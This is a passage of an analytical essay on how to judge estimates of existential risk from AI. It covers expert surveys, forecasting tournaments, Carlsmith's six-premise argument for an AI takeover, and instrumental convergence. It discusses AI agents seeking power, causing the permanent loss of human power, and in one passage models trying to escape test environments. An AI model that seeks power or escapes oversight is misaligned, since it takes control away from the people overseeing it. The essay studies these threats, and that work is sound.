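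The title of the historian Niall Ferguson's *The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them* suggests the third comparison, in which AI is the arrival of a stronger party. The history of such arrivals is grim. The Aztec and Inca empires fell to small Spanish forces and their local allies, though Japan and Siam kept their independence from stronger European powers. However, the weaker people survived in some form in most of these encounters, so the class is better evidence about loss of control than about extinction. The stronger groups were also human beings who wanted land and labour. Andreessen would reply that a program wants nothing and so cannot be a party to an encounter. In the text, Ferguson says the obvious comparison is with research on nuclear and biological weapons, which would be a fourth class with its own record.

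Forecasters often deal with this by averaging several classes. Suppose someone gives the doomsday class a weight of 60 percent, the technologies 30 percent and the unequal encounters 10 percent. The average is about 9 percent, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the class with the least weight. Cutting that weight to 1 percent and giving the difference to the doomsday class would lower the average to just over 2 percent. Two people with the same historical knowledge can reach estimates that differ by a factor of four because they disagree about whether AI is at all like a rival group. Historical counts can't resolve that disagreement, because it is about what AI systems are and will become.

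### A record that only survivors can read

Any list of past predictions of human extinction will contain none that came true, because if one had, nobody would be left to compile the list.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) applies this kind of reasoning to the impact that helped kill off the dinosaurs. A much larger impact might have killed our ancestors too, and a much smaller one might have spared the dinosaurs, so humans could only have found traces of an impact within a narrow range of sizes. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) concluded that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would have prevented their existence. They wrote that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to extinguish humanity.

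If they are right, humanity's survival so far gives no reassurance, and the frequency standard fails completely for extinction. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that they are wrong, using a slightly extended version of their model. In it, a supervolcano erupts before each generation with probability *P*, and life survives each eruption with probability *Q*. Jack, who is born in a late generation, knows *Q* and wants to estimate *P* from the eruptions in the geological record.

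If an eruption is fatal nine times in ten, *Q* is 10 percent. In a world where *P* is 50 percent, half of generations pass without an eruption, and 5 percent have an eruption that life survives. Survivors therefore find eruptions in only 5/55, or about 9 percent, of past generations. Their world would seem much safer than it is, which is the supposed shadow.

But worlds like that seldom last. Only about 1 in 400 would get through ten generations, compared with 39 percent of worlds where *P* is 10 percent. So if Jack finds one eruption in ten generations, he has good reason to think that he lives in the safer kind of world. In general, the probability that life survives *n* generations with *k* eruptions is proportional to

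(*PQ*)ᵏ (1 − *P*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Since *Q* is the same whatever *P* is, it drops out when Jack compares different values of *P*, leaving the same calculation he would use if eruptions were never fatal. The low count of eruptions and the low chance of surviving in a dangerous world cancel out, so the ordinary frequency is the right guide.

*Against Anthropic Shadow* makes the point with Russian roulette. You pick one of two revolvers at random, one with a single bullet in its six chambers and the other with five, then pull the trigger and survive. You could not have observed any other result, but you should still put the odds at five to one that you picked the safer gun.

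A defender of the shadow can answer that the universe may contain so many inhabited planets that some observers would find a long record of survival however dangerous planets are. In that case, whether our survival is still evidence depends on which observers we should count ourselves among, which is the reference class problem again. The dispute is open, but Thomas has the stronger argument on the ordinary assumption that Jack's survival was not guaranteed.

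Humanity's survival so far sets a useful limit on the risk of natural extinction. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years, and the rule of three puts the chance of natural extinction below about 1 in 100,000 a year. A claim that asteroids or volcanoes give us a 1 percent chance of extinction this year is therefore almost certainly wrong. The same record sets no comparable limit on the risk from AI, which has existed for less than a century.

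For AI, frequencies can rule out only extreme claims about systems already in use. If chatbots had carried an even chance of ending humanity every year since the public began to use them, we would have had only a 1 in 16 chance of surviving this long. Counts of smaller events will be more useful. Companies can record how often their models try to get out of test environments or break into other systems, as in the Hugging Face case, and whether the rate rises as the models improve. Such figures could show a growing hazard that a count of catastrophes would miss. They still would not show how likely a break-in at one company is to lead to the loss of human control over everything, because nobody has data on how often that happens.

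## Judging by expert estimates

When there is no data on how often something happens, people can still ask experts how likely it is. Volcanologists did this on the Caribbean island of Montserrat in the 1990s, when officials had to decide which areas to evacuate. Under the expert-elicitation standard, which applies the same practice to AI, alarm is excessive if it implies probabilities well above the range that informed people give under systematic questioning.

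Quoting individual experts isn't enough, because almost any view has some expert support. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, considers it effectively zero. A researcher has to ask many experts the same question, including those who never sign open letters.

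### Turning opinions into a number

The question experts are asked has to specify an event and a deadline, or people who give different answers may not disagree. Someone who says 2 percent may mean extinction this century, while someone who says 20 percent may mean any lasting loss of human control, however far off.

The researcher then has to combine the answers. Suppose five experts say 0.1, 1, 5, 10 and 70 percent. The median, or middle answer, is 5 percent. The mean is about 17 percent, and four-fifths of it comes from the 70 percent answer. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together, is about 3 percent, because very low answers affect it more. No rule determines which of these is the correct summary, so a headline about what "experts think" depends partly on which one the researcher chose.

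If some questions will have known answers soon, the researcher can also score people. Forecasting tournaments use the Brier score, as *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) explains. In its simplest form, it is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Low scores are good. Someone who believes the probability is *p* but states *r* can expect a score of

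*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*²,

which is lowest when *r* equals *p*. A person who believes 10 percent can expect a score of 0.09 for saying so and 0.25 for saying 50 percent, so exaggeration costs them points.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for weighting experts by such records. The experts first answer "seed" questions from their own field. The researcher already knows the answers or will soon learn them. For each question, the experts give a range that they are 90 percent sure contains the answer. An expert whose ranges contain the answer 18 times out of 20 is well calibrated, while one whose ranges contain it only 8 times is overconfident. Cooke's method, which the scientists on Montserrat used, gives the most weight to experts who are both well calibrated and precise, and it can give the worst performers no weight.

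Suitable seed questions are hard to find for AI. A researcher can score people's predictions of benchmark results or chip sales, but must then assume that skill at these predictions carries over to judging whether humanity will survive.

### What researchers and forecasters have said

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the best-known survey of AI researchers, conducted in autumn 2023 with 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. A subset of 1,321 estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 5 percent and the mean was 16 percent. A smaller survey a year earlier had produced almost the same figures.

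Two other randomly chosen groups saw different wordings. One estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. This is only one way the outcome could happen, so it can't be more likely than the outcome itself, but the median estimate was 10 percent, twice that for the original question. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome feel more probable. The other group's question added a deadline of 100 years, and its median was 5 percent, the same as with no deadline. Perhaps researchers think the danger will come within a century if it comes at all, or perhaps they paid little attention to the deadline.

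Of the 671 people whom Grace and colleagues asked, 55 percent said that concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Yet in the whole survey, 58 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Many researchers seem to think both that the public is confused about AI and that the danger is real, so they were not simply repeating public fears.

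The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, gave people much more time to think. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on it. They were 80 superforecasters, who had done exceptionally well in earlier tournaments on short-term questions, and 89 specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others of their own type, and finally argued in mixed groups.

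The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). For extinction caused by AI by 2100, the median AI expert said 3 percent and the median superforecaster 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, and another quarter said 0.25 percent or less. Three quarters of the superforecasters said 1 percent or less. The organisers had paid participants to persuade each other, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion had not materially changed either group's estimates.

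Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a study in which 22 people, some chosen because they were worried about AI and others because they were sceptical, worked together to find out why they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. They looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the best they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. Their estimates were closer when they considered the next thousand years and a broader category of severe harm, which also included large falls in population or wellbeing. The worried group put the chance of AI causing such harm at 40 percent, and the sceptics put it at 30 percent. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon the harm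 might come and how severe it might be.

The institute's newest figures come from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys more than 300 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists and people who work in the industry. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty, and a single median doesn't show either.

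Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports expert estimates, collected in May and June 2026, of the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. If AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant to human workers, the median estimate is 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median estimates for the same years are 1, 5 and 10 percent. Extinction would require far more deaths, so the same experts' estimates for it should be lower.

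In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report much more alarming estimates from a different survey. They questioned 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts see everyone's anonymous answers and reasons after each round and can revise their own. Assuming no new safety measures, the experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. For dangerous capabilities, such as helping to design weapons, the average estimate was 21.5 percent.

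These experts were answering a different question from the LEAP panel. Saeri and colleagues counted a million deaths as a catastrophe, but also 100 billion dollars in losses or serious damage to democracy. When the institute asked the LEAP experts about an AI-driven event that would kill at least 50 people or cost at least 100 billion dollars, their median estimate was a 62 percent chance by 2050. A newspaper could accurately report that experts see a one-in-five chance of catastrophe by 2030 or that they see less than one in a hundred, depending on its source.

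| Study | Outcome | Who answered | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | AI researchers | 5% (median) |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | AI experts | 3% (median) |
| | | Superforecasters | 0.38% (median) |
| Adversarial collaboration, published 2024 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | Worried group | 20% |
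| | | Sceptical group | 0.12% |
| LEAP, 2026 | More than a tenth of humanity dies, by 2100 | Experts, if progress is slow | 2% (median) |
| | | Experts, if progress is rapid | 10% (median) |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 survey | A million deaths, $100 billion lost or similar harm, by 2030 | Experts on dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (mean) |

Wording can matter even more than these differences suggest. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of some rare events gave answers almost a million times lower than those who did not, roughly the difference between 5 percent and 1 in 15 million. The experiment can't show whether reminding people how small a probability can be corrects a habit of saying "5 percent" for anything unlikely or pulls their answers down towards the examples. AI researchers are more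 used to numbers than most graduates and may give steadier estimates, but their doubled estimate for loss of control suggests that wording affects them too.

Professional forecasters can also misread their own questions. One question discussed in *Introducing LEAP* asked people to predict how panel members would later describe the pace of AI progress. The institute reported the answers as if they were probabilities of the progress itself, and corrected the post after a reader pointed out the mistake.

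### The mathematical olympiad

Some of the 2022 tournament's short-term questions now have answers. One was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's review of the results, reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by 2025 and specialists 8.6 percent.

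On that forecast, the superforecasters' Brier score was about 0.95 and the specialists' was about 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. One bad miss is weak evidence, because something with a 2.3 percent chance should still happen about once in 43 times. But forecasters also underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7 percent, and specialists gave it 24.6 percent. The four misses aren't independent evidence, though, since anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI progress would probably get all four wrong.

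It is tempting to conclude that superforecasters must also have underestimated the danger. Whether they did depends on how they reached their estimates. A forecaster can think of the chance of catastrophe as a product:

chance of very capable AI × chance of catastrophe if it arrives.

Suppose someone in 2022 put the chance of very capable AI at 40 percent and the chance of catastrophe once it exists at 1 percent, for a total of 0.4 percent. If rapid progress convinces this person that very capable AI is certain, the total rises to 1 percent, which is two and a half times as high but only a twentieth of the worried group's estimate in the adversarial collaboration. Most of the disagreement may be about the chance of catastrophe once such AI exists, and an AI winning a maths medal is little evidence about that.

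The olympiad result still matters somewhat, because the speed of progress may affect both parts of the product. The LEAP experts judged a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Forecasters who share that view, and who in 2022 expected slow progress, should therefore raise their estimates, but the size of the increase depends on conditional judgments that nobody has tested.

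The specialists' better record on AI doesn't show that their fears were right either. In the same tournament, specialists expected machines to capture about 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters expected 320,000. The real figure was about 10,000. Specialists may expect rapid progress in their own fields, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on carbon capture.

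Over all 38 questions settled so far, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Neither could individually beat a simple rule that recent trends would continue. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is good evidence for combining forecasts on questions like these. But the institute found almost no correlation between a person's short-term accuracy and their estimate of long-term risks. Giving more weight to the most accurate forecasters would therefore do little to settle the dispute, since they would be about as divided as everyone else.

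Feedback can improve forecasts of AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jacob Steinhardt collected predictions of benchmark results from 2021 to 2023. By the second year, machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters still underestimated progress. Nobody can learn from extinction forecasts in this way. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock support such forecasting but admit that feedback is slow and that good short-term proxies for long-term outcomes are hard to find.

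### Who answers, and who influences whom

Grace and colleagues received responses from only 15 percent of the researchers they contacted, which is normal for a large expert survey. Among those who responded, 38 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. The share of everyone contacted who held that view could range from about 6 percent, if none of the nonrespondents held it, to about 91 percent, if all of them did. The true share is probably not close to either extreme, but the results alone can't rule out a substantial bias.

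*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) shows how large the effect of self-selection might be. Before the event, audience members answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Their median answer fell between 40 and 60 percent, about ten times the researchers' median. Changes to the wording and two more years of AI progress may explain some of the gap, but the audience had chosen to attend an event about extinction, so it was not a random sample. The study by Saeri and colleagues has a milder form of this problem. Many of its experts nominated themselves, and all rated only the risks they specialised in, which may be the ones they worry about most.

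Narayanan and Kapoor think self-selection generally inflates expert estimates of AI risk, because belief in AI's power draws people into the field and also makes disaster easier to imagine. Self-selection can also lower estimates, since someone who thought AI was likely to kill everyone might choose another career.

It's also unclear who counts as informed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Only about a fifth had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power and resources. A person can be excellent at training image classifiers without having considered whether this idea is right. But a sample limited to people who had studied these ideas closely would consist largely of those who had found them worrying enough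 to study.

Even a perfectly representative sample would have a further weakness, because experts read the same papers and talk to each other. Averaging cancels errors only if people make them independently. If each of *n* experts is equally error-prone, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is *c*, their average is as reliable as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

independent experts. With 1,321 researchers and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to two. With a correlation of 0.1 it is about ten. Nobody knows the true correlation for extinction estimates, but the formula shows why a thousand answers may contain far less information than the number suggests.

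In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the main question from the 2023 survey. Their median answer was 10 percent, and nine-tenths of the answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The equivalent range for the human researchers was 0 to 70 percent. Kauk attributes the models' closer agreement to shared training data, which may include the survey's results. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Human experts also know what earlier surveys found, so if their estimates converge over the next few years, they may only be copying one another.

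### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these estimates. They accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they argue that nobody can justify a particular probability of human extinction from AI to someone who doubts it.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify an estimate of AI risk. The first is to appeal to past cases, but they think none are similar enough. The second is to calculate the risk from a theory, as scientists partly can for asteroids. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to large ones, and physics gives some idea of how big an impact would have to be to cause a global disaster. There is no comparable theory of how AI companies, governments and future systems will behave. The third is personal judgment, and they found no special knowledge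 or models behind the forecasts in the tournament they examined. Participants had speculated about whether AI might cool the planet to help its computers, or go into space for resources and leave humans alone.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record is not enough reason to trust a forecaster's unexplained estimates of rare risks, because large errors in those estimates hardly affect the forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1 percent, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. The second forecaster overstates some risks ten-thousandfold. Yet on the Brier score, the expected extra penalty for stating *r* when the truth is *p* is (*r* − *p*)², which is never more than 0.0001 here. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a trillion forecasts to tell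 the two apart confidently using Brier scores, and a hundred million using logarithmic scores.

This is a powerful objection to treating 1 percent as meaningfully different from one in a million, but it applies much less to larger errors. A forecaster who gives 30 percent to many events that never happen will soon have a visibly bad record. So forecasting scores can't show whether the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is far too high, but they could identify someone who habitually predicts disaster, provided that person also makes predictions that others can check.

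The usual reply is that governments can't avoid estimating. A minister who refuses to restrict AI because nobody knows the risk is acting as if the risk were too small to justify the restriction. If the minister doesn't write down a number, nobody can examine that assumption. Calling the risk "negligible" or "serious" is also an estimate, only a vaguer one.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay supports this reply. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a comparison of probabilities. They also mention Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15 percent. They say this is about a thousand times higher than what they would call optimistic, which implies a limit of about 0.015 percent.

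But they can accept that every decision assumes something about the risk without accepting survey medians as the right assumption. We can judge that a policy would make things worse without knowing how bad things are now. They recommend policies that would help whether the risk is large or negligible, and a minister could adopt those without settling on a figure. They also place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom. This is a reasonable political principle, but it concerns who must justify a policy, not how large the danger is.

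Like Ungar's, their argument undermines charges of exaggeration as well as charges of complacency. Narayanan and Kapoor call the typical view in the AI safety community "rather alarmist". They could consistently mean that its members are more confident than their evidence allows, but not that the members' estimates exceed the true risk by some known amount.

Experts can also use numbers to express how much they don't know. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one side and three hidden sides that might also have stars. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. Stating both figures separates what is known from what is possible. For AI extinction, the lower figure might be close to zero and the upper one uncomfortably high, but the range would accurately show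 how little the evidence settles.

### What a median of 5 percent rules out

Suppose we nevertheless take the 2023 survey at face value. The median answer was 5 percent, and the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so the top of that middle half was between 19 and 24 percent. The middle nine-tenths of the answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

Someone who calls the risk negligible, meaning less than 1 in 1,000, need not agree with the median researcher but should probably allow some chance that the median researcher is right. If they give the median researcher's estimate of 5 percent a weight of *w* and otherwise put the risk at zero, their overall estimate is 5 percent times *w*. This is below 1 in 1,000 only if *w* is under 2 percent, so they must be more than 98 percent sure that their own reasoning is better than the median researcher's.

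Someone who considers catastrophe certain is in a similar position. If they put the risk at 100 percent before considering the median researcher's view, giving that view more than about 1 percent weight lowers their overall estimate below 99 percent.

Either person could be right. If Andreessen has shown that programs can't have goals of the relevant kind, then a 2 percent weight for the other side may even be too high. About one researcher in twenty answered zero or close to it, so he would not be alone. But such confidence has to come from an argument, because the survey doesn't support it.

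The survey does very little to show whether concern is disproportionate for people between these extremes. Estimates of 5 percent and 15 percent differ by a factor of three, yet both are in the middle half of the profession's answers. Scott Alexander's range of one in five to one in three is higher than most answers but well within the middle nine-tenths. Someone at 15 percent who moved halfway to the median would be at 10 percent, which would hardly change how alarmed they were.

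A forecast with a deadline has to meet a stricter standard. The engineer who is certain that AI will kill everyone by 2030 is far outside the range of expert estimates, since the median LEAP expert gives a 1 percent chance of a much smaller catastrophe by then, even if progress is rapid. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent within a decade is harder to judge. It is at least twice the chance that the median LEAP expert gives the smaller catastrophe by 2050, again assuming rapid progress. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave extinction a chance of 12 percent or more, but by 2100 rather than within a decade. Hubinger is clearly more worried than most of the experts in these studies. Whether the figure is excessive depends on whether Hubinger has better reasons than they do, and a survey that collects only numbers can't show that.

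## Judging by the arguments for the risk

We can also examine Hubinger's reasons, or anyone else's, without asking how many experts share them. Under the structural-argument standard, alarm is excessive if the argument behind it fails or supports a smaller risk than the alarmed person claims. For example, someone who is certain of doom is too alarmed if their argument supports only a 5 percent credence.

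Neither a bad argument for a danger nor a self-interested warning shows that the danger is absent. An engineer's prediction that a bridge will fall may rest on an arithmetic error, but the bridge may still be weak.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the case for an AI takeover by 2070 into six premises about AI agents with three properties. The agents outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people.

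Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true, so the probabilities can simply be multiplied.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such agents becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Agents that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
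| 4. Some agents in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Premises 3 and 5 lower the overall probability most. Premise 3 rests on the fact that developers select AI systems for how well they score on measured behaviour, without directly setting the systems' goals or understanding them well. A system with the wrong goals may therefore look good enough to release. Carlsmith still gave the premise a probability below 50%, because tests should expose many bad systems, companies that release them would face lawsuits and angry customers, and fifty years is a long time to find a solution. On premise 5, he noted that a trillion dollars in damage equals about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than humans losing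 control.

He called his figures unstable. Using low and high values for the premises, he got totals from about 1 to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10 percent, but he did not say there which premises had changed.

Lowering premises 3 and 5 to 10 percent each, and leaving the other four alone, gives a total of 0.3 percent, while raising both to 80 percent gives 21 percent. None of these estimates is extreme for a single step, yet the second total is more than sixty times the first. The argument is therefore a poor way to arrive at a precise number, but it is more useful for finding out which step somebody doubts. Andreessen, who thinks a program can't have goals, has to reject the idea that such agents are possible, while a person who trusts governments to react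 in time can accept the first four premises and reject the fifth.

### Can multiplying give the wrong answer?

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) record a common objection to arguments of this kind, that disaster depends on many conditions and won't happen if any one of them fails. They reply that AI is already harmful and becomes more dangerous as it becomes more sophisticated, but that doesn't answer the objection. A better reply is that an outcome that depends on many steps can still be likely. If six steps each have a 95 percent chance, the chance of all six happening is about 74 percent.

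Nate Soares thinks that multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps usually gives an answer that is much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares worries that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability of around 50 percent. Six such steps come to 1.6 percent and three come to 12.5 percent, so the answer depends on how many steps someone divides the argument into. Soares calls this the multi-stage fallacy and takes an example from the forecaster Nate Silver. In 2015 Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump about an even chance at each, and arrived at 2 percent.

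Some invented numbers show what can go wrong. Suppose there was a 20 percent chance that Trump was an unusually strong candidate, who would clear each hurdle with 90 percent probability, and an 80 percent chance that he was an ordinary one, who would clear each with 40 percent probability. Before the race, his chance at any particular hurdle is 50 percent. But his chance of clearing all six is

0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ ≈ 0.11,

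or 11 percent, which is seven times what we get by multiplying six 50s. A candidate who has cleared five hurdles is probably the strong kind, so his chance at the sixth is about 87 percent.

Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise assuming that the earlier ones are true, so his method is correct in principle. Soares doubts that people really imagine the earlier premises having come true before they estimate the next one. For example, if governments and companies have failed badly enough for AI agents to do a trillion dollars of damage, we should expect less of their efforts to contain the damage. Carlsmith replied that a hidden cause connecting several steps should become a premise itself. He also thinks that some claims do require many things to happen, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and, shortly afterward, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating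 them. In a discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he added that refusing to break a claim into parts can hide how much it requires.

Soares assigned 85, 95 and 95 percent to the premises of a three-premise version, which multiply to 77 percent. Soares's figures for the six-premise version came to 69 percent. Soares considers both totals too low, but they estimate nearly the same thing, and the eight-point gap between them came only from dividing the argument differently.

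Multiplying can also overstate a risk, because people who avoid extreme numbers avoid very low ones. If the right figure for premise 3 is 1 percent and a cautious person won't go below 10 percent, the product will be ten times too high. A detailed story can also make each step seem more likely than it is. Similarly, AI researchers gave a higher estimate when a survey question named loss of control as the cause. Carlsmith had a similar doubt about his own argument, which felt to him like "a very specific way things could go". He added that most of the people he discusses it with are worried about AI.

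The result also depends on which outcome is divided into steps. Soares sketches an argument that humanity will survive to 2070 only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) is fairly easy, and researchers handle the problem competently. If these conditions have probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, the chance of survival is 22.5 percent. Soares doesn't endorse these numbers, but they look as modest as Carlsmith's. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* similarly argues that Carlsmith should ask how humanity might reach a state where catastrophe is very unlikely, rather than how it might avoid catastrophe.

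A person who gets a 5 percent risk from one version and a 77.5 percent risk from the other has inconsistent beliefs, and shouldn't report either figure until they have found out why they differ.

### The case for near-certainty

Soares later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, human extinction is almost certain. They want an international ban, and a reader who expected the ban to succeed could accept their whole argument and still think extinction unlikely.

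The arguments for the risk rely on a few general claims rather than a forecast of particular events. Developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI system's behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals directly, and many different goals would produce the same good scores. Evolution is a precedent. It selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but left us with a taste for sweetness, and we went on to invent sweeteners with no food value. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence's goals to end up just as far from what its makers wanted, and they think very few of the futures it would most prefer include people. They also think it would win any conflict with humans, much as a strong chess program will beat a beginner even though nobody can predict its moves.

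General claims like these can come true in many ways, so they can be more probable than a detailed story. But a chain of four claims has a 95 percent chance of holding only if each is about 99 percent certain, and not all of these are. Carlsmith, for instance, doesn't find the comparison with evolution especially strong, because developers, unlike evolution, can look for unwanted goals and try to correct them. He also thinks there is some chance that AI systems will simply do what people train them to do.

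Even someone who finds no weak link has to allow for a mistake they haven't noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made this point about very small risks, such as the chance that a particle collider would destroy the earth. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. Writing *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the argument being sound, the full probability is

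P(*X*) = P(*X* if *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* if not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The second half of the formula is then one in a million. The total is just over that, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

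One in a thousand is a low estimate of the share of published scientific papers that are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

The same correction lowers very high estimates. Suppose an argument implies a 99 percent chance of doom, but there is a 20 percent chance that it has a serious flaw, and the risk is 5 percent if it does. The overall risk is then 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2, or about 80 percent. If the chance of a flaw is 50 percent, the overall risk falls to 52 percent. To remain about 99 percent sure of doom, a person would have to be almost certain that the argument has no serious flaw, which is hard to justify when the argument is about minds that nobody has built.

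Ord and colleagues point out that a conclusion is better supported when several independent arguments lead to it, because all of them would have to fail to leave it without support. However, most arguments for near-certain doom assume that a superintelligence would pursue some goal relentlessly, so an error in that assumption would weaken them all.

Allowing for a flawed argument hardly changes moderate estimates. If the argument behind Carlsmith's 5 percent has the same 20 percent chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1 percent in that case, the total is 4.2 percent. Andreessen's argument that AI has no goals needs a larger correction, because it supports a near-zero risk of takeover only if it is right.

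### Would AI agents seek that much power?

Carlsmith's third and fourth premises rely on instrumental convergence, the supposed tendency of very different systems to seek power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that its defenders have good reasons to say that power would help an agent achieve many different goals, but that they need a much stronger claim. It doesn't follow that most agents will pursue power, let alone enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

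In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to close the gap with mathematics, proving theorems about agents that choose between keeping their options open and shutting down. Suppose an agent can reach five final states if it keeps running and one if it shuts down. If we shuffle the values it places on the six states, its favourite will be one of the five in five-sixths of the shuffles. In this sense, "most" sets of values favour staying on.

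Thorstad replies that nobody gives an AI system its values by shuffling. It isn't just luck that a person who helps an old lady across the street doesn't want to rob her, and listing more crimes the person could commit doesn't make any of them more likely. Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. By Turner's method of counting, most agents would enter it. So either the danger is easy to fix, or counting states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. This is a convincing objection to treating the theorems as predictions.

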